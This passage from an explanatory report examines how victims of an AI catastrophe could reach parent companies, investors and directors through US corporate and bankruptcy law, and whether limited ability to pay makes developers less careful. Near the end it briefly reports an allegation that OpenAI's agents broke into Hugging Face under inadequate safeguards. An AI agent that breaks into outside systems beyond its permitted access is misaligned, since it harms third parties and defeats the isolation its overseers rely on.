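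## Can owners, parent companies and investors keep their own assets out of reach?

Most of the money that Lac-Mégantic's victims received came from companies other than the bankrupt railway. An AI developer's victims would also look for other payers, starting with its parent company, its shareholders, the cloud companies that invested in it and its directors. Because of limited liability, none of them owes the developer's debts merely for owning or running it, so victims need another legal reason to make them pay. US law offers several, and the most promising ones usually depend on the outsider's own conduct.

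### Piercing the corporate veil

A court "pierces the corporate veil" when it ignores the separation between a company and its owner and makes the owner pay the company's debts. The details vary by state, but courts generally look for evidence of two things. The owner must have controlled the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, for example by mixing their bank accounts, skipping board meetings or leaving it with almost no capital. The owner must also have used the company for fraud or a similar injustice. In *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court gave fraud as the main example of such misuse and confirmed that a parent does not owe a subsidiary's debts just because it owns the shares.

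Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cross-border guide to parent company liability for foreign subsidiaries* (2021) describes the threshold for parent liability as high. In a 1991 study of 637 US decisions involving corporate groups, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts had pierced the veil in 237, or 37%. That figure probably overstates a typical victim's chances, since people tend to litigate the question only when they have some evidence of abuse. Thompson also found that courts pierced less often in tort cases than in contract cases, and never to reach the shareholders of a public company. Investors who bought Anthropic shares on Nasdaq therefore have about as much protection as an investor can have against claims by people the company harms.

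A large group can easily keep separate accounts and hold the right meetings for each subsidiary. The claimants' best remaining argument would be that the group gave its AI subsidiary far too little money for the risks it was taking. Courts count this against the owner, but few will pierce the veil for that reason alone.

### What the parent did itself

A parent company is always liable for its own wrongs, and a court can hold it liable for them without piercing the corporate veil. In *Bestfoods*, the US government wanted CPC to pay for cleaning up pollution from its subsidiary's chemical plant. CPC had chosen the subsidiary's directors and filled its senior jobs with CPC people. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because people who work for both companies can act for the subsidiary when they run it. But a parent that runs the plant itself is directly liable. To be liable this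 way, it must "manage, direct, or conduct" operations specifically related to the pollution, or decisions about complying with environmental rules. The Court sent the case back because one CPC employee with no position at the subsidiary had played a conspicuous part in handling the plant's toxic risks.

*Bestfoods* concerned a pollution statute, but the Illinois Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to ordinary negligence in *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007). According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Parent Corporations and Their Subsidiaries' Liabilities* (2008), two employees had died in a fire at a subsidiary's refinery, and their estates blamed the parent's budget cuts. The court held that a parent can be liable if it specifically directs a subsidiary to follow a budget strategy that makes injuries foreseeable, but not merely for setting general financial targets.

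So the evidence that matters is about who decided how long to test a model, how much to spend on safeguards and whether to release it. Emails from the parent's executives about a launch date would help victims more than a chart showing that the parent owned every share.

### Money that has already left the company

Fraudulent-transfer law lets a bankruptcy trustee, or the company itself in Chapter 11, recover some of what the company gave away before it failed. A trustee can undo a transfer that the company made with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. Even without that intent, the trustee can undo a transfer if the company received less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent or left with "unreasonably small capital". A dividend almost automatically meets the condition about value, because shareholders give nothing in return.

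The made-up developer from the earlier example owed its victims $100 billion and could pay them only 8 cents on the dollar. If a trustee recovered the $40 billion the developer had paid to shareholders, the victims would receive 40 cents on the dollar, even after sharing the money with suppliers and landlords.

Recovering a dividend would be hard if the company paid it before the disaster, while it was still solvent. The trustee would have to argue that the company kept too little capital for the risks it could reasonably foresee. The developer's own warnings about catastrophic misuse would support this argument, but no court has decided how much capital a company needs for a disaster that may never happen. Bankruptcy law also protects many payments for securities when the money passes through a bank or broker, which can include share buybacks, unless the trustee proves actual intent to cheat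 creditors.

Time limits are also strict. The Third Circuit's *In re Whittaker Clark & Daniels Inc* (2026) notes that the federal rule covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, while state laws typically allow four years. If a disaster occurred in 2028 and the developer filed only after losing in court in 2033, owners would keep most dividends paid before the disaster unless creditors had challenged them earlier.

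Fraudulent-transfer law is probably more useful against a profitable group that regularly moves its AI subsidiary's cash to the parent than against OpenAI and Anthropic, which have taken in far more from investors than they have paid out to them.

### Directors and officers

An executive who personally takes part in a tort can be liable for it, whatever happens to the company. Altman is already a defendant in some of the suits against OpenAI. Directors who only supervised are much less likely to be liable. Under Delaware law, a claim that they failed to supervise must show bad faith, such as making no attempt to set up a system for reporting safety problems, or knowingly ignoring its warnings. A board that held regular safety briefings would normally win even if it made a terrible decision.

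Directors are more exposed over dividends. Delaware makes them personally liable for up to six years afterward if they willfully or negligently approve an illegal dividend, and a company's charter can't remove this liability. They have a defense if they relied in good faith on accountants or other experts.

Even a successful suit against directors would recover little of a catastrophic liability. Most directors don't have billions of dollars, and the insurance that companies buy for them usually covers hundreds of millions at most.

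### The bankrupt company may own the victims' claims

A victim with a good case against a parent or a buyer may lose the right to bring it once the developer files for bankruptcy. Whittaker, Clark & Daniels and its affiliates sold their chemicals and talc business to Brenntag in 2004 for about $200 million. Brenntag refused to take on their asbestos liabilities, which stayed with the sellers, now shells with few assets. About 2,700 people sued, and one won $29 million. When the shells filed for bankruptcy in 2023, it was too late to challenge most of the sale as a fraudulent transfer.

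The victims still had successor-liability claims, which can make the buyer of a business pay for the seller's torts. The Third Circuit ruled that these claims belonged to the bankrupt shells and not to the individual victims. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Third Circuit Confirms Scope of Estate-Owned Claims in Bankruptcy* (2025), a claim belongs to the bankrupt company if it existed when the case began and depends on the company's relationship with the third party being sued, but stays with the victim if it depends on what the third party did. By the same reasoning, most veil-piercing claims belong to the company, while a claim that a parent was itself negligent remains with the victim.

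This let the shells settle with Brenntag for about $535 million on behalf of all victims, subject to the bankruptcy court's approval. That can be good for victims, because they would share money that might otherwise have gone to whoever sued first. But the people who negotiate the price may not act in the victims' interests. The shells' ultimate parent was an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway, and another Berkshire company was financially backing Brenntag on some of these claims. In an AI case, a bankrupt subsidiary's managers might have to decide how much the parent that appointed them should pay. Victims' main protections would be the judge and their official committee.

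The ruling may not be final. The talc victims have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the shells filed their opposition in November, according to Mealey's (2026).

### How the Texas two-step works

The rules above concern outsiders who were already separate from the failed company, but in a Texas two-step, a company creates the separation after people have been hurt. The Fourth Circuit's *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026) describes a two-step by CertainTeed, a building-products maker that had spent about $2 billion on asbestos lawsuits between 2002 and 2019 and still faced about 60,000 claims.

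1. CertainTeed used a Texas law that allows a company to split in two, a step that lawyers call a "divisional merger". A company from elsewhere can move to Texas just for this. Georgia-Pacific, which pioneered the two-step in 2017, was there for less than five hours, according to the Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's *Whitehouse, Hawley, Durbin, Sykes, Gooden Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to End ‘Texas Two-Step’* (2026). Francus notes that Delaware, Pennsylvania and Arizona have similar laws.
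2. The old company ceased to exist. One of its successors, DBMP, took all the asbestos liabilities, $25 million in cash and a small business worth about $150 million. A new CertainTeed took everything else.
3. The new CertainTeed signed a funding agreement, in which it promised without any upper limit to pay DBMP's asbestos liabilities and the costs of its bankruptcy.
4. DBMP filed for Chapter 11 alone. The automatic stay froze the lawsuits against it.
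5. The bankruptcy court then issued an injunction that also stopped asbestos suits against the new CertainTeed, its affiliates and the old company's distributors.
6. The court is supposed to estimate the total liability and approve a trust to pay it. In early 2026, more than six years after the split, the case had still not reached that point.

The Fourth Circuit's majority thought critics had misunderstood the arrangement, since CertainTeed "did not protect one single dollar" from asbestos claims. On paper that is right, because the funding agreement backs DBMP's debts with the whole new company. But the owners gain in other ways. CertainTeed had been paying claimants an average of $80 million a year, and at that rate the stay has postponed roughly half a billion dollars of payments. The bankruptcy also imposes the compulsory cap on payments that Brubaker objects to. The absolute priority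 rule gives victims little leverage, because it applies only to the shell's owners, and the shareholders of the valuable company are outside the case.

### How much distress do courts require?

Chapter 11 does not generally require a company to be insolvent, so challengers usually argue that a healthy company has filed in bad faith. Courts have reached quite different conclusions on that argument.

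| Case | Financial distress required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson's first attempt, 2021–23 (Third Circuit) | The shell's own distress must be apparent and immediate | Dismissed |
| Johnson & Johnson's second attempt, 2023–24 (Third Circuit) | The same | Dismissed |
| Johnson & Johnson's third attempt, 2024–25 (Houston bankruptcy court) | The ruling turned on other problems | Plan rejected |
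| 3M's Aearo, 2022–23 (Indianapolis bankruptcy court) | A real need to reorganize financially | Dismissed |
| Georgia-Pacific's Bestwall, since 2017, and DBMP, since 2020 (Fourth Circuit) | Insolvency not needed; challengers must show bad faith and futility | Both continue |

Johnson & Johnson faced about 38,000 lawsuits alleging that its talc powder caused cancer. It moved those claims into a new company, LTL, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2021. LexBlog's *Third Circuit Dismisses LTL Mass Tort Bankruptcy* (2023) reports that LTL could draw on up to $61.5 billion from Johnson & Johnson. The Third Circuit dismissed the case because a company with that much money was not in immediate distress. The judge who wrote the opinion called the funding agreement "an ATM disguised as a contract", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Ropes & Gray's *The Music Stops on the Texas Two-Step*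 (2023) points out that a shell may therefore be unable to file for bankruptcy because its parent has funded it properly.

Within hours of the dismissal, LTL replaced the agreement with a smaller one from Johnson & Johnson, worth about $30 billion, and filed for bankruptcy again. According to a second Third Circuit opinion, LTL's chief legal officer admitted that the change was a response to the court's concerns. That case failed too. Johnson & Johnson tried a third time in Houston through another new company, Red River Talc, after holding an advance vote on a plan worth roughly $9 billion. In March 2025 the judge rejected the plan because of voting irregularities and because it released too many parties other than the bankrupt company from claims. Johnson & Johnson then went back to fighting the lawsuits in the ordinary courts.

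Aearo's bankruptcy was not strictly a two-step, because the earplug maker had been a 3M subsidiary since 2008. But 3M also gave Aearo an uncapped funding agreement. The bankruptcy court refused to extend the stay to 3M, so the earplug lawsuits against the parent continued. The court later dismissed the bankruptcy because Aearo was financially healthy and had 3M's backing.

In the Fourth Circuit, which includes North Carolina, anyone seeking to dismiss a bankruptcy case must show both that the company filed in subjective bad faith and that reorganization is objectively futile. A company with a rich parent can nearly always show that reorganization isn't futile. In Bestwall's case, the court ruled in August 2025 that federal courts have jurisdiction whether or not the company is insolvent, but it left open whether a solvent company's filing might be in bad faith. The full court voted 8 to 6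 against rehearing the case (HSF Kramer, 2026), and the Supreme Court declined to hear it on June 1, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy*, 2026).

DBMP's victims raised that issue, but only as a reason to lift the stay. The Fourth Circuit ruled against them in February 2026. Judge King dissented, calling the circuit a "safe haven" for "ultra-wealthy corporations". The victims have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. In early November the Court told DBMP to respond, rather than rejecting the petition outright.

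DBMP's success is limited reassurance for an AI developer, which could not use the procedure the majority relied on heavily. That procedure, section 524(g), is for asbestos trusts and also protects related companies. The majority saw no bad faith in using it for its stated purpose.

Congress may also intervene. The U.S. Senate's *Consumer Protection and Corporate Accountability in Bankruptcy Act of 2026* (2026), which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in April, would let courts dismiss a bankruptcy case for either bad faith or futility, ending the Fourth Circuit's requirement to show both. Courts would have to find bad faith if the company had split in the previous four years. Victims could keep suing solvent affiliates if their claims concern at least 100 people and a "product, material, or substance", so AI victims would have to persuade a court that a model fits those words. The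 Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee.

A drawback of the presumption is that the bill makes no exception for a company that really is insolvent. Suppose an AI developer split off a division for ordinary business reasons and went bankrupt after a disaster three years later. A creditor close to winning a judgment could ask the court to dismiss the bankruptcy and then try to collect ahead of all the other victims.

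### Purdue and releases for owners

Owners can also offer to put money into the bankruptcy in return for a third-party release, which frees someone who is not bankrupt from victims' claims. The Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. They had taken about $11 billion out of the company and at first offered to contribute about $4.3 billion, according to Midpage's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2024). In exchange, Purdue's plan would have ended all opioid lawsuits against them, including lawsuits by victims who had refused the deal.

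The Supreme Court rejected Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy plan by 5 votes to 4 in June 2024. It held that a Chapter 11 plan can't discharge claims against someone who isn't bankrupt unless the people who hold those claims consent (SCOTUSblog, *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.*). The Sacklers, who owned Purdue, wanted a discharge without surrendering their own assets to the court. The four dissenters warned that the ruling would harm victims, because owners have less reason to pay if they can still be sued.

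The *Purdue* decision has several limits. Section 524(g) exempts asbestos cases. O'Melveny's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P. and the Future of Nonconsensual Third-Party Releases* (2024) lists three questions the Court left open: what counts as consent, whether a plan can release outsiders if it pays the victims in full, and what happens to plans already carried out. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether people consent by failing to return a form. That could matter a great deal for an AI developer with millions of affected users, because most of them would not return one. *Purdue* also doesn't stop a bankrupt company from settling claims that belong to it, as Whittaker did with Brenntag.

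Purdue negotiated a replacement plan, which a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2025. The Sacklers will pay between $6.5 billion and $7 billion over 15 years, more than they offered under the plan with the forced release, even though creditors who do not agree to release them can still sue. But the family already faced thousands of lawsuits and had billions of dollars to protect. A company with a weaker connection to a disaster may prefer to risk being sued rather than pay into a settlement. Most of the outside companies that paid into the Lac-Mégantic fund had that kind of weaker connection, and a US plan could no longer promise them the same protection without the victims' consent.

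### A model inside a large group

The obstacles to suing a parent company matter less for Alphabet because Google offers Gemini through its own search and cloud businesses. Victims could therefore sue Google, which owns much of the group's wealth, for its own conduct.

xAI is a more difficult case. If it caused a catastrophe, victims would have to show that SpaceX, its owner, abused the corporate form or took part in the harmful decisions. They would also need to know which company owns what. Trout counted the Colossus supercomputer in xAI's favor when he judged its ability to pay, but Inter Capital describes Anthropic's contract for Colossus as one with SpaceX. If the machines belong to SpaceX, they are out of reach of people with claims only against xAI. If xAI once owned them and gave them up for too little, its trustee could try to get them or their value back, subject to the time limits.

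A rich group might also try a two-step, moving the liability into a shell company that then files for bankruptcy. Suppose Alphabet owed $125 billion, which it could probably pay over several years. In the Third Circuit, a shell with Alphabet's full backing would probably fail the distress test. In the Fourth Circuit, it would have a better chance of staying in bankruptcy, but without section 524(g) it would struggle to resolve future claims from people the model had not yet harmed. *Purdue* would prevent the shell's bankruptcy plan from releasing claims against Alphabet for its own wrongs without the claimants' consent. The shell might still be able to settle veil-piercing and successor claims against Alphabet.

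### A specialist with cloud investors

Cloud companies own large minority stakes in the specialist developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after its restructuring in October 2025. A claimant would have almost no chance of piercing the corporate veil against them, because that requires a degree of control that a minority investor rarely has.

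Cloud companies that invest in AI developers face a bigger risk as sellers, because they offer the developers' models to their own customers. In most states, a business that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes, even if another company made it. Some states protect sellers that merely passed the product along, but several of these withdraw the protection when the manufacturer is insolvent, as it would be here. Victims would still have to show that access to a model is a product rather than a service. If they succeeded, their claims would rest on the cloud company's own sales, so the developer's bankruptcy could not release those claims without the victims' consent.

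If the cloud company paid for an injury, it might want the developer to reimburse it. The Bankruptcy Code disallows such claims while they are still contingent, so the bankruptcy estate doesn't pay twice for the same injury.

OpenAI's other major owner is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which California has sued alongside the company. The Foundation chooses the company's directors, which would not make it liable under *Bestfoods*. But under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in 2025, a safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. If the committee reviewed a dangerous model and allowed its release, victims could argue that the Foundation took part in the decision that harmed them. A parent with no say over safety would be harder to sue, so the *Bestfoods* rule gives owners a reason to avoid safety decisions even where their supervision might help. The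 Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI, which would be nearly worthless if OpenAI were insolvent.

### Splitting the company before or after the harm

If a company splits after a disaster, the victims are already its creditors, so a trustee can challenge the split as a fraudulent transfer if it moves the best assets away from them for little in return. A generous funding agreement avoids that problem but may leave the shell too well funded to stay in bankruptcy. Johnson & Johnson spent more than three years looking for an amount that would avoid both problems. A developer that owes several times what it is worth has no use for the maneuver, since it cannot fund a shell and can file for ordinary Chapter 11 itself.

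A split made years before any harm is much safer for the owners. Francus contrasts the two-step with what the law professor Lynn LoPucki called the "death of liability", in which a group plans ahead so that the company that commits the tort never owns much. An AI group could place its models in a subsidiary that rents chips from one affiliate, licenses software from another and sends its spare cash to the parent. After a disaster, there might be no recent transfer to undo. The proposed Senate bill would not help either if the split were more than four years old.

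Such a subsidiary would have trouble signing large contracts. A chip supplier or major customer would probably ask the parent to guarantee the subsidiary's promises, but the guarantee would protect only the party that negotiated it. Tort victims would still have to seek compensation from the subsidiary. Their best hope of reaching the parent's assets would be to show that the parent itself had made the harmful decisions. To avoid that, the parent would have to let the subsidiary's managers decide alone when to release its most valuable technology, and few parents would accept that.

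## Does limited ability to pay make a developer less careful?

Keeping assets out of victims' reach reduces what they can collect after a disaster, and it may also make the disaster more likely. Owners who can lose only part of what their company might owe have less reason to prevent the harm. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, but researchers disagree about how much of AI developers' behavior their basic model explains.

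### The model

Shavell published the standard model in 1986, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives the simplest version. A company's activity might cause an accident that would do harm *h*. The company has assets *y* and spends *x* on care. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was at fault.

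The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*

The company can never pay more than it has, so its own expected cost is:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*h*, *y*)

Here min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If the company can pay in full, the two formulas are the same, and the company chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. If it can't, its formula leaves out the harm that exceeds its assets.

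From society's perspective, the company should keep spending on care until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. If *p*′(*x*) is the change in probability per extra dollar, that point is where −*p*′(*x*) · *h* = 1. The company stops sooner, where −*p*′(*x*) · *y* = 1. If its assets are 30% of the harm, one more dollar of care at that point would prevent about $3.33 of expected harm.

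How much less care the company takes depends on how effectively care prevents accidents. If doubling spending on care halves the probability of an accident, the company's best level of spending rises with the square root of its assets. A company with assets worth 30% of the harm would then spend about 55% of what it should, making an accident about 1.8 times as likely.

### A $100 billion accident

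Suppose an AI developer with $30 billion in assets has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. Safeguards costing $4 billion would cut that chance to 5%.

The safeguards are worth buying from society's point of view, because they reduce the expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion. But the developer can lose only $30 billion. Its expected loss falls from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, so it would be spending $4 billion to save $1.5 billion. It declines. The saving to the developer is 5% of its assets, so it would buy the safeguards only if it had more than $80 billion. (Liability insurance changes this calculation, for better or worse depending on how well the insurer can check the developer's precautions.)

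The developer is also too willing to take on risky projects. Suppose the project that creates this danger would earn $6 billion. The developer expects to lose $3 billion from a possible accident, so it goes ahead. The expected harm without safeguards is $10 billion, so society is $4 billion worse off. The project would be worth doing only if it earned more than $9 billion, the cost of the safeguards plus the expected harm that remains, but the developer would do it for anything over $3 billion.

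Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to train a more capable model or publish its weights. Safety regulation can force a company to take particular precautions, but Shavell points out that a company that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the expected harm that remains, so it can still take on too many risky projects. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) likewise predicts that companies with too little wealth will choose the wrong scale of operation as well as the wrong level of care.

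### If the developer is liable only when at fault

Most claims against an AI developer would probably require proof of some kind of fault. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the care a court expects owes nothing, even if an accident happens. This gives the developer more reason to take care. In the example, the $4 billion of safeguards would remove the whole 10% risk of losing everything, instead of half of it. The developer would buy them if it had more than $40 billion of assets, compared with $80 billion under strict liability. With only $30 billion, it would still decline, since it would spend $4 billion to avoid an expected loss of $3 billion.

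Shavell found the same pattern in general, with negligence able to produce the right level of care even when the company's assets are smaller than the harm. But this works only if a court would notice that a safeguard was missing and hold the company at fault for it. A developer can't easily tell what a court would expect while the industry's safety standards are still changing. Negligence also does less to discourage risky projects, because a careful company pays for none of the harm it causes, however rich it is. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the comparison between the two rules also depends on whether care requires money or only effort.

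### When a nearly bankrupt company spends too much on care

Shavell's model treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce the money victims can collect from the company, but real safety work costs money. In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, Beard (1990) showed that a company at risk of bankruptcy may therefore take too much care instead of too little, because part of the money it spends on care would otherwise have gone to its creditors.

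Suppose a company has $60 billion and a 90% chance of causing $80 billion of harm. It could spend $10 billion to cut that chance to 80%. This would be a waste for society, because it prevents only $8 billion of expected harm. But without the spending, the owners have a 10% chance of keeping $60 billion, which is worth $6 billion on average. With it, they have a 20% chance of keeping $50 billion, which is worth $10 billion. So they spend the money, and there is an 80% chance that the harm happens anyway and the victims receive $10 billion less.

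Beard's effect is strong here only because the accident is so likely. In the earlier example, if the safeguards are treated as a cash expense, the developer would buy them once it had $76 billion in assets, rather than $80 billion. Shavell notes that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, and Trout concludes that it would do little to offset the lack of care about rare catastrophes.

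### Precautions that limit the damage

Trout adds that Beard's effect applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, not to care that makes it less severe. Companies that can't pay in full have especially little reason to limit the damage. If the developer with $30 billion could reduce a $100 billion disaster to $60 billion, it would gain nothing, because it would lose all $30 billion either way. If the disaster had a 10% chance of happening, the reduction would save the victims an expected $4 billion.

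An AI developer might reduce the harm from a disaster through monitoring that catches an attack on its first day, or a staged release that limits how many people can misuse a new AI system before anyone discovers a flaw. The economic model implies that a developer facing damages several times its assets would neglect these precautions more than measures to prevent the disaster altogether.

It also matters who is at risk. Shavell points out that a company has a reason besides liability to protect its own customers, who will pay less for a product they believe is dangerous. A bank that might buy an AI agent can ask how often the agent makes mistakes. People who might die in an engineered pandemic aren't negotiating with the developer, so its incentive to protect them depends more on liability.

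### Choosing to have fewer assets

Owners can often choose how much money to leave in the company. Suppose the developer in the first example has $85 billion. If it buys the safeguards, its expected cost is $8.25 billion: $4 billion for the safeguards plus a 5% chance of losing $85 billion. If the owners instead took out $55 billion well before any accident and skipped the safeguards, their expected cost would fall to $3 billion, a 10% chance of losing the remaining $30 billion. They would be $5.25 billion better off, but the expected harm to other people would rise by $5 billion.

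Fraudulent-transfer law often can't recover payments made that early. Shavell's 2005 article notes that companies can also increase their assets, for instance by selling shares. The specialist AI developers have done this so far.

### Evidence from polluters

The best evidence that limited liability makes companies less careful comes from the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *Bestfoods* on when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. Some federal appeals courts had held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely could have, while others used a narrower test. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents gained protection where those tests had applied, while little changed elsewhere.

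*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this difference as a natural experiment. It examined toxic ground pollution, such as chemicals dumped in landfills, at plants owned by subsidiaries, and compared the change in regions where parents had gained protection with the change elsewhere. The data came from the Environmental Protection Agency and covered 6,953 parent companies. The comparison accounted for trends affecting each chemical and each parent, so a fall in demand for one chemical, for example, would not distort the result.

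| Outcome after parents gained protection | Change |
|---|---|
| Toxic ground pollution, over five years | Up 5% to 9% |
| Investment in cleaner production processes | Down 15% to 17% |
| Changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping | No clear change |
| Output and employment | No clear change |

The pattern fits Shavell's account of care. The increase in pollution was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, whose parents might otherwise have had to pay. Akey and Appel also found larger effects where the parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, and where executives' pay rewarded them for taking risks. Investors seem to have expected the protection to be valuable, as the share prices of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the Court heard the case.

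The plants in the study produced about as much as before but less cleanly, which doesn't support the other half of Shavell's theory, that companies take on too much risky activity. Akey and Appel suggest that this is because clean-up and pollution control are often fixed costs, which don't affect the cost of making one more ton of a chemical. Much AI safety work is also a fixed cost that comes before release. If developers respond the same way, one shielded from liability might release the same models on the same schedule with less testing.

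A 5% to 9% increase in pollution is fairly small, but the ruling removed only the parent's backup liability, and the sums at stake were usually modest, since the average cleanup under the federal program cost about $43 million. Pollution is also steady and measurable. A company deciding how much to spend on guarding against a disaster that has never happened has much less to go on, and outsiders would find it harder to notice if it spent too little.

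A legal change in the other direction had the opposite effect. In 2008, a court decision involving Apex Oil made it harder for companies to cancel some clean-up duties in Chapter 11, which left less for their other creditors. Those creditors therefore had a reason to push companies near bankruptcy to pollute less. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that bond prices fell, lenders charged more, and some companies that released the pollutants in question cut their emissions. The rules about which debts bankruptcy cancels can therefore affect a company's behavior long before it files.

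The wider evidence is more mixed. Trout cites studies in which companies with thin profits had less safe products or more injuries at work. Akey and Appel mention several studies that found no sign of distressed companies taking extra risks.

### The dispute over AI developers

The law student Ben Gil Friedman thinks inability to pay is a major reason AI developers spend too little on safety. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* lists it first among three causes, ahead of the race between companies and slow regulation. No company could pay for a disaster as costly as COVID-19, so beyond a certain point a developer has no financial reason to keep adding precautions. According to Trout, Gabriel Weil also treats inability to pay as the industry's main distortion.

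Trout used to be closer to this view. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended compulsory insurance partly because developers could not pay for a catastrophe. In 2025 he concluded, to his own surprise, that other pressures were at least as important. He asked readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but this conclusion weakens the textbook argument for making companies buy insurance, so it doesn't look self-serving. (He still favors compulsory insurance, for other reasons.)

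His alternative explanations fit into Shavell's model quite easily, because each one changes a different number in it.

Competition for market share makes care more expensive, because a developer that delays a release to test it loses customers to its rivals. Most of this loss isn't a loss to society, since the customers still get a product. Trout cites press reports that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or had run them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. He doesn't think the race harms every kind of safety. Companies work hard to stop their models from making things up because customers notice, but preventing a rare catastrophe brings in no sales.

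Overconfidence leads managers to underestimate the probability of an accident. Start-up founders tend to be optimistic, and Trout expects the developer that moves fastest to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Rare accidents don't correct this mistake the way frequent ones would.

Future profits raise the amount at stake, because owners who lose their company to its creditors lose those profits too. Trout takes this point from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. In their model, a company that mainly fears a huge liability may take even more care than a company with unlimited money would, while one that mainly fears running out of cash takes less care than Shavell's model predicts. Trout thinks the AI start-ups are mostly in the second position, because they worry more about falling behind than about being sued.

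The table applies these changes to the same $4 billion of safeguards. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Developer's situation | Cost of safeguards to developer | Expected saving to developer | Buys them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $100 billion | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Has only $30 billion | 4 | 1.5 | No |
| Has $30 billion, plus future profits worth $60 billion | 4 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Can pay in full, but the delay loses $3 billion of profit to rivals | 7 | 5 | No |
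| Can pay in full, but managers think the risk is a tenth of its true size | 4 | 0.5 | No |
| Has only $30 billion, and managers think the risk is a tenth of its true size | 4 | 0.15 | No |

The strongest point in Trout's favor is that a rich developer can also be careless if it is racing competitors or overconfident, and giving it more money would not make it more careful.

### It depends on the size of the disaster

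Much of the disagreement between Trout and Friedman comes from the size of the loss each considered. Trout tested whether developers could pay $20 billion, while Friedman had in mind something as costly as a $16 trillion pandemic.

OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth about $1.25 trillion in November 2026, and most of that value was expected future profit. Their owners therefore had far more than $80 billion to lose, so in the $100 billion example they would have had reason to buy the safeguards. For harms of this size, Trout seems right that any carelessness would need an explanation other than inability to pay.

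For a $16 trillion disaster, the owners' stake is about 8% of the harm. Spending $1 billion on care would make sense to them if it cut the probability of the disaster by at least 0.08 percentage points, whereas a cut of 0.006 points would be enough to justify it for society. The owners therefore undervalue care by a factor of about 13. This is slightly worse than the effect of managers who underestimate the risk tenfold, so Trout's ranking of the causes doesn't hold for disasters this large.

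The two errors multiply, so a developer that made both would value care at less than 1% of what it is worth. Making the developer able to pay would fix only one error, and might not change any decisions if its managers still thought the disaster was nearly impossible.

Small developers would be unable to pay for much smaller harms. Trout put Mistral's valuation at about $6 billion in 2025, which is about 5% of the damage done by Hurricane Katrina. Mistral's limited ability to pay could therefore make its owners less careful about harms much smaller than a pandemic.

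A company's valuation is only a rough guide to what its owners would lose. PG&E's shareholders, for example, kept a diluted stake after its bankruptcy. The people who make the decisions may also have less to lose than the shareholders, since they can take their skills to a rival.

### What evidence could settle it

Comparing Alphabet with a struggling start-up would not help much. Both sides would expect Alphabet to be more careful, since it can pay for more harm and is less desperate for revenue. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 has the same problem as a test, because it greatly increased the money available to victims but also gave the company more to spend on the AI race.

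A better test would change a developer's ability to pay while leaving the competition alone. If SpaceX promised to cover xAI's liabilities, for example, much more money would immediately be at stake, but xAI would have the same rivals and managers. A court ruling that made parent companies liable for AI subsidiaries in some states and not others would be better still, because researchers could copy the design of the pollution study. The affected developers should test for longer if inability to pay matters a lot, especially for harms to people who aren't their customers, and should change little if Trout is right.

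The opposite test would be a case where competition eased, perhaps because a developer's closest rival had to withdraw a model, while the developer's finances stayed the same. Trout's account implies that the developer would then take more time over safety. Shavell's model gives no reason to expect this.

Researchers can also look at harms that a developer could easily pay for, since inability to pay can't explain carelessness about those. California alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The direct damage was presumably tiny compared with OpenAI's value. If California proves that the safeguards were inadequate, it would count in Trout's favor, but not conclusively, because the measures that isolate test agents also protect against much larger disasters, which OpenAI could not pay for.

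The most direct evidence would be internal documents, which lawsuits sometimes uncover. A memo rejecting a safeguard because the company could never lose more than it was worth would support Friedman, while one rejecting it because a competitor was about to launch would support Trout.

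## Would compulsory insurance close the gap?

If a developer is careless because it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, the law could require it to buy insurance from a company that can. Insurance would provide money for victims after a disaster, and the premium could give the developer a reason to prevent one. How well this works depends on how large the policy is, what it excludes, and whether the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

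### How a premium changes the incentive

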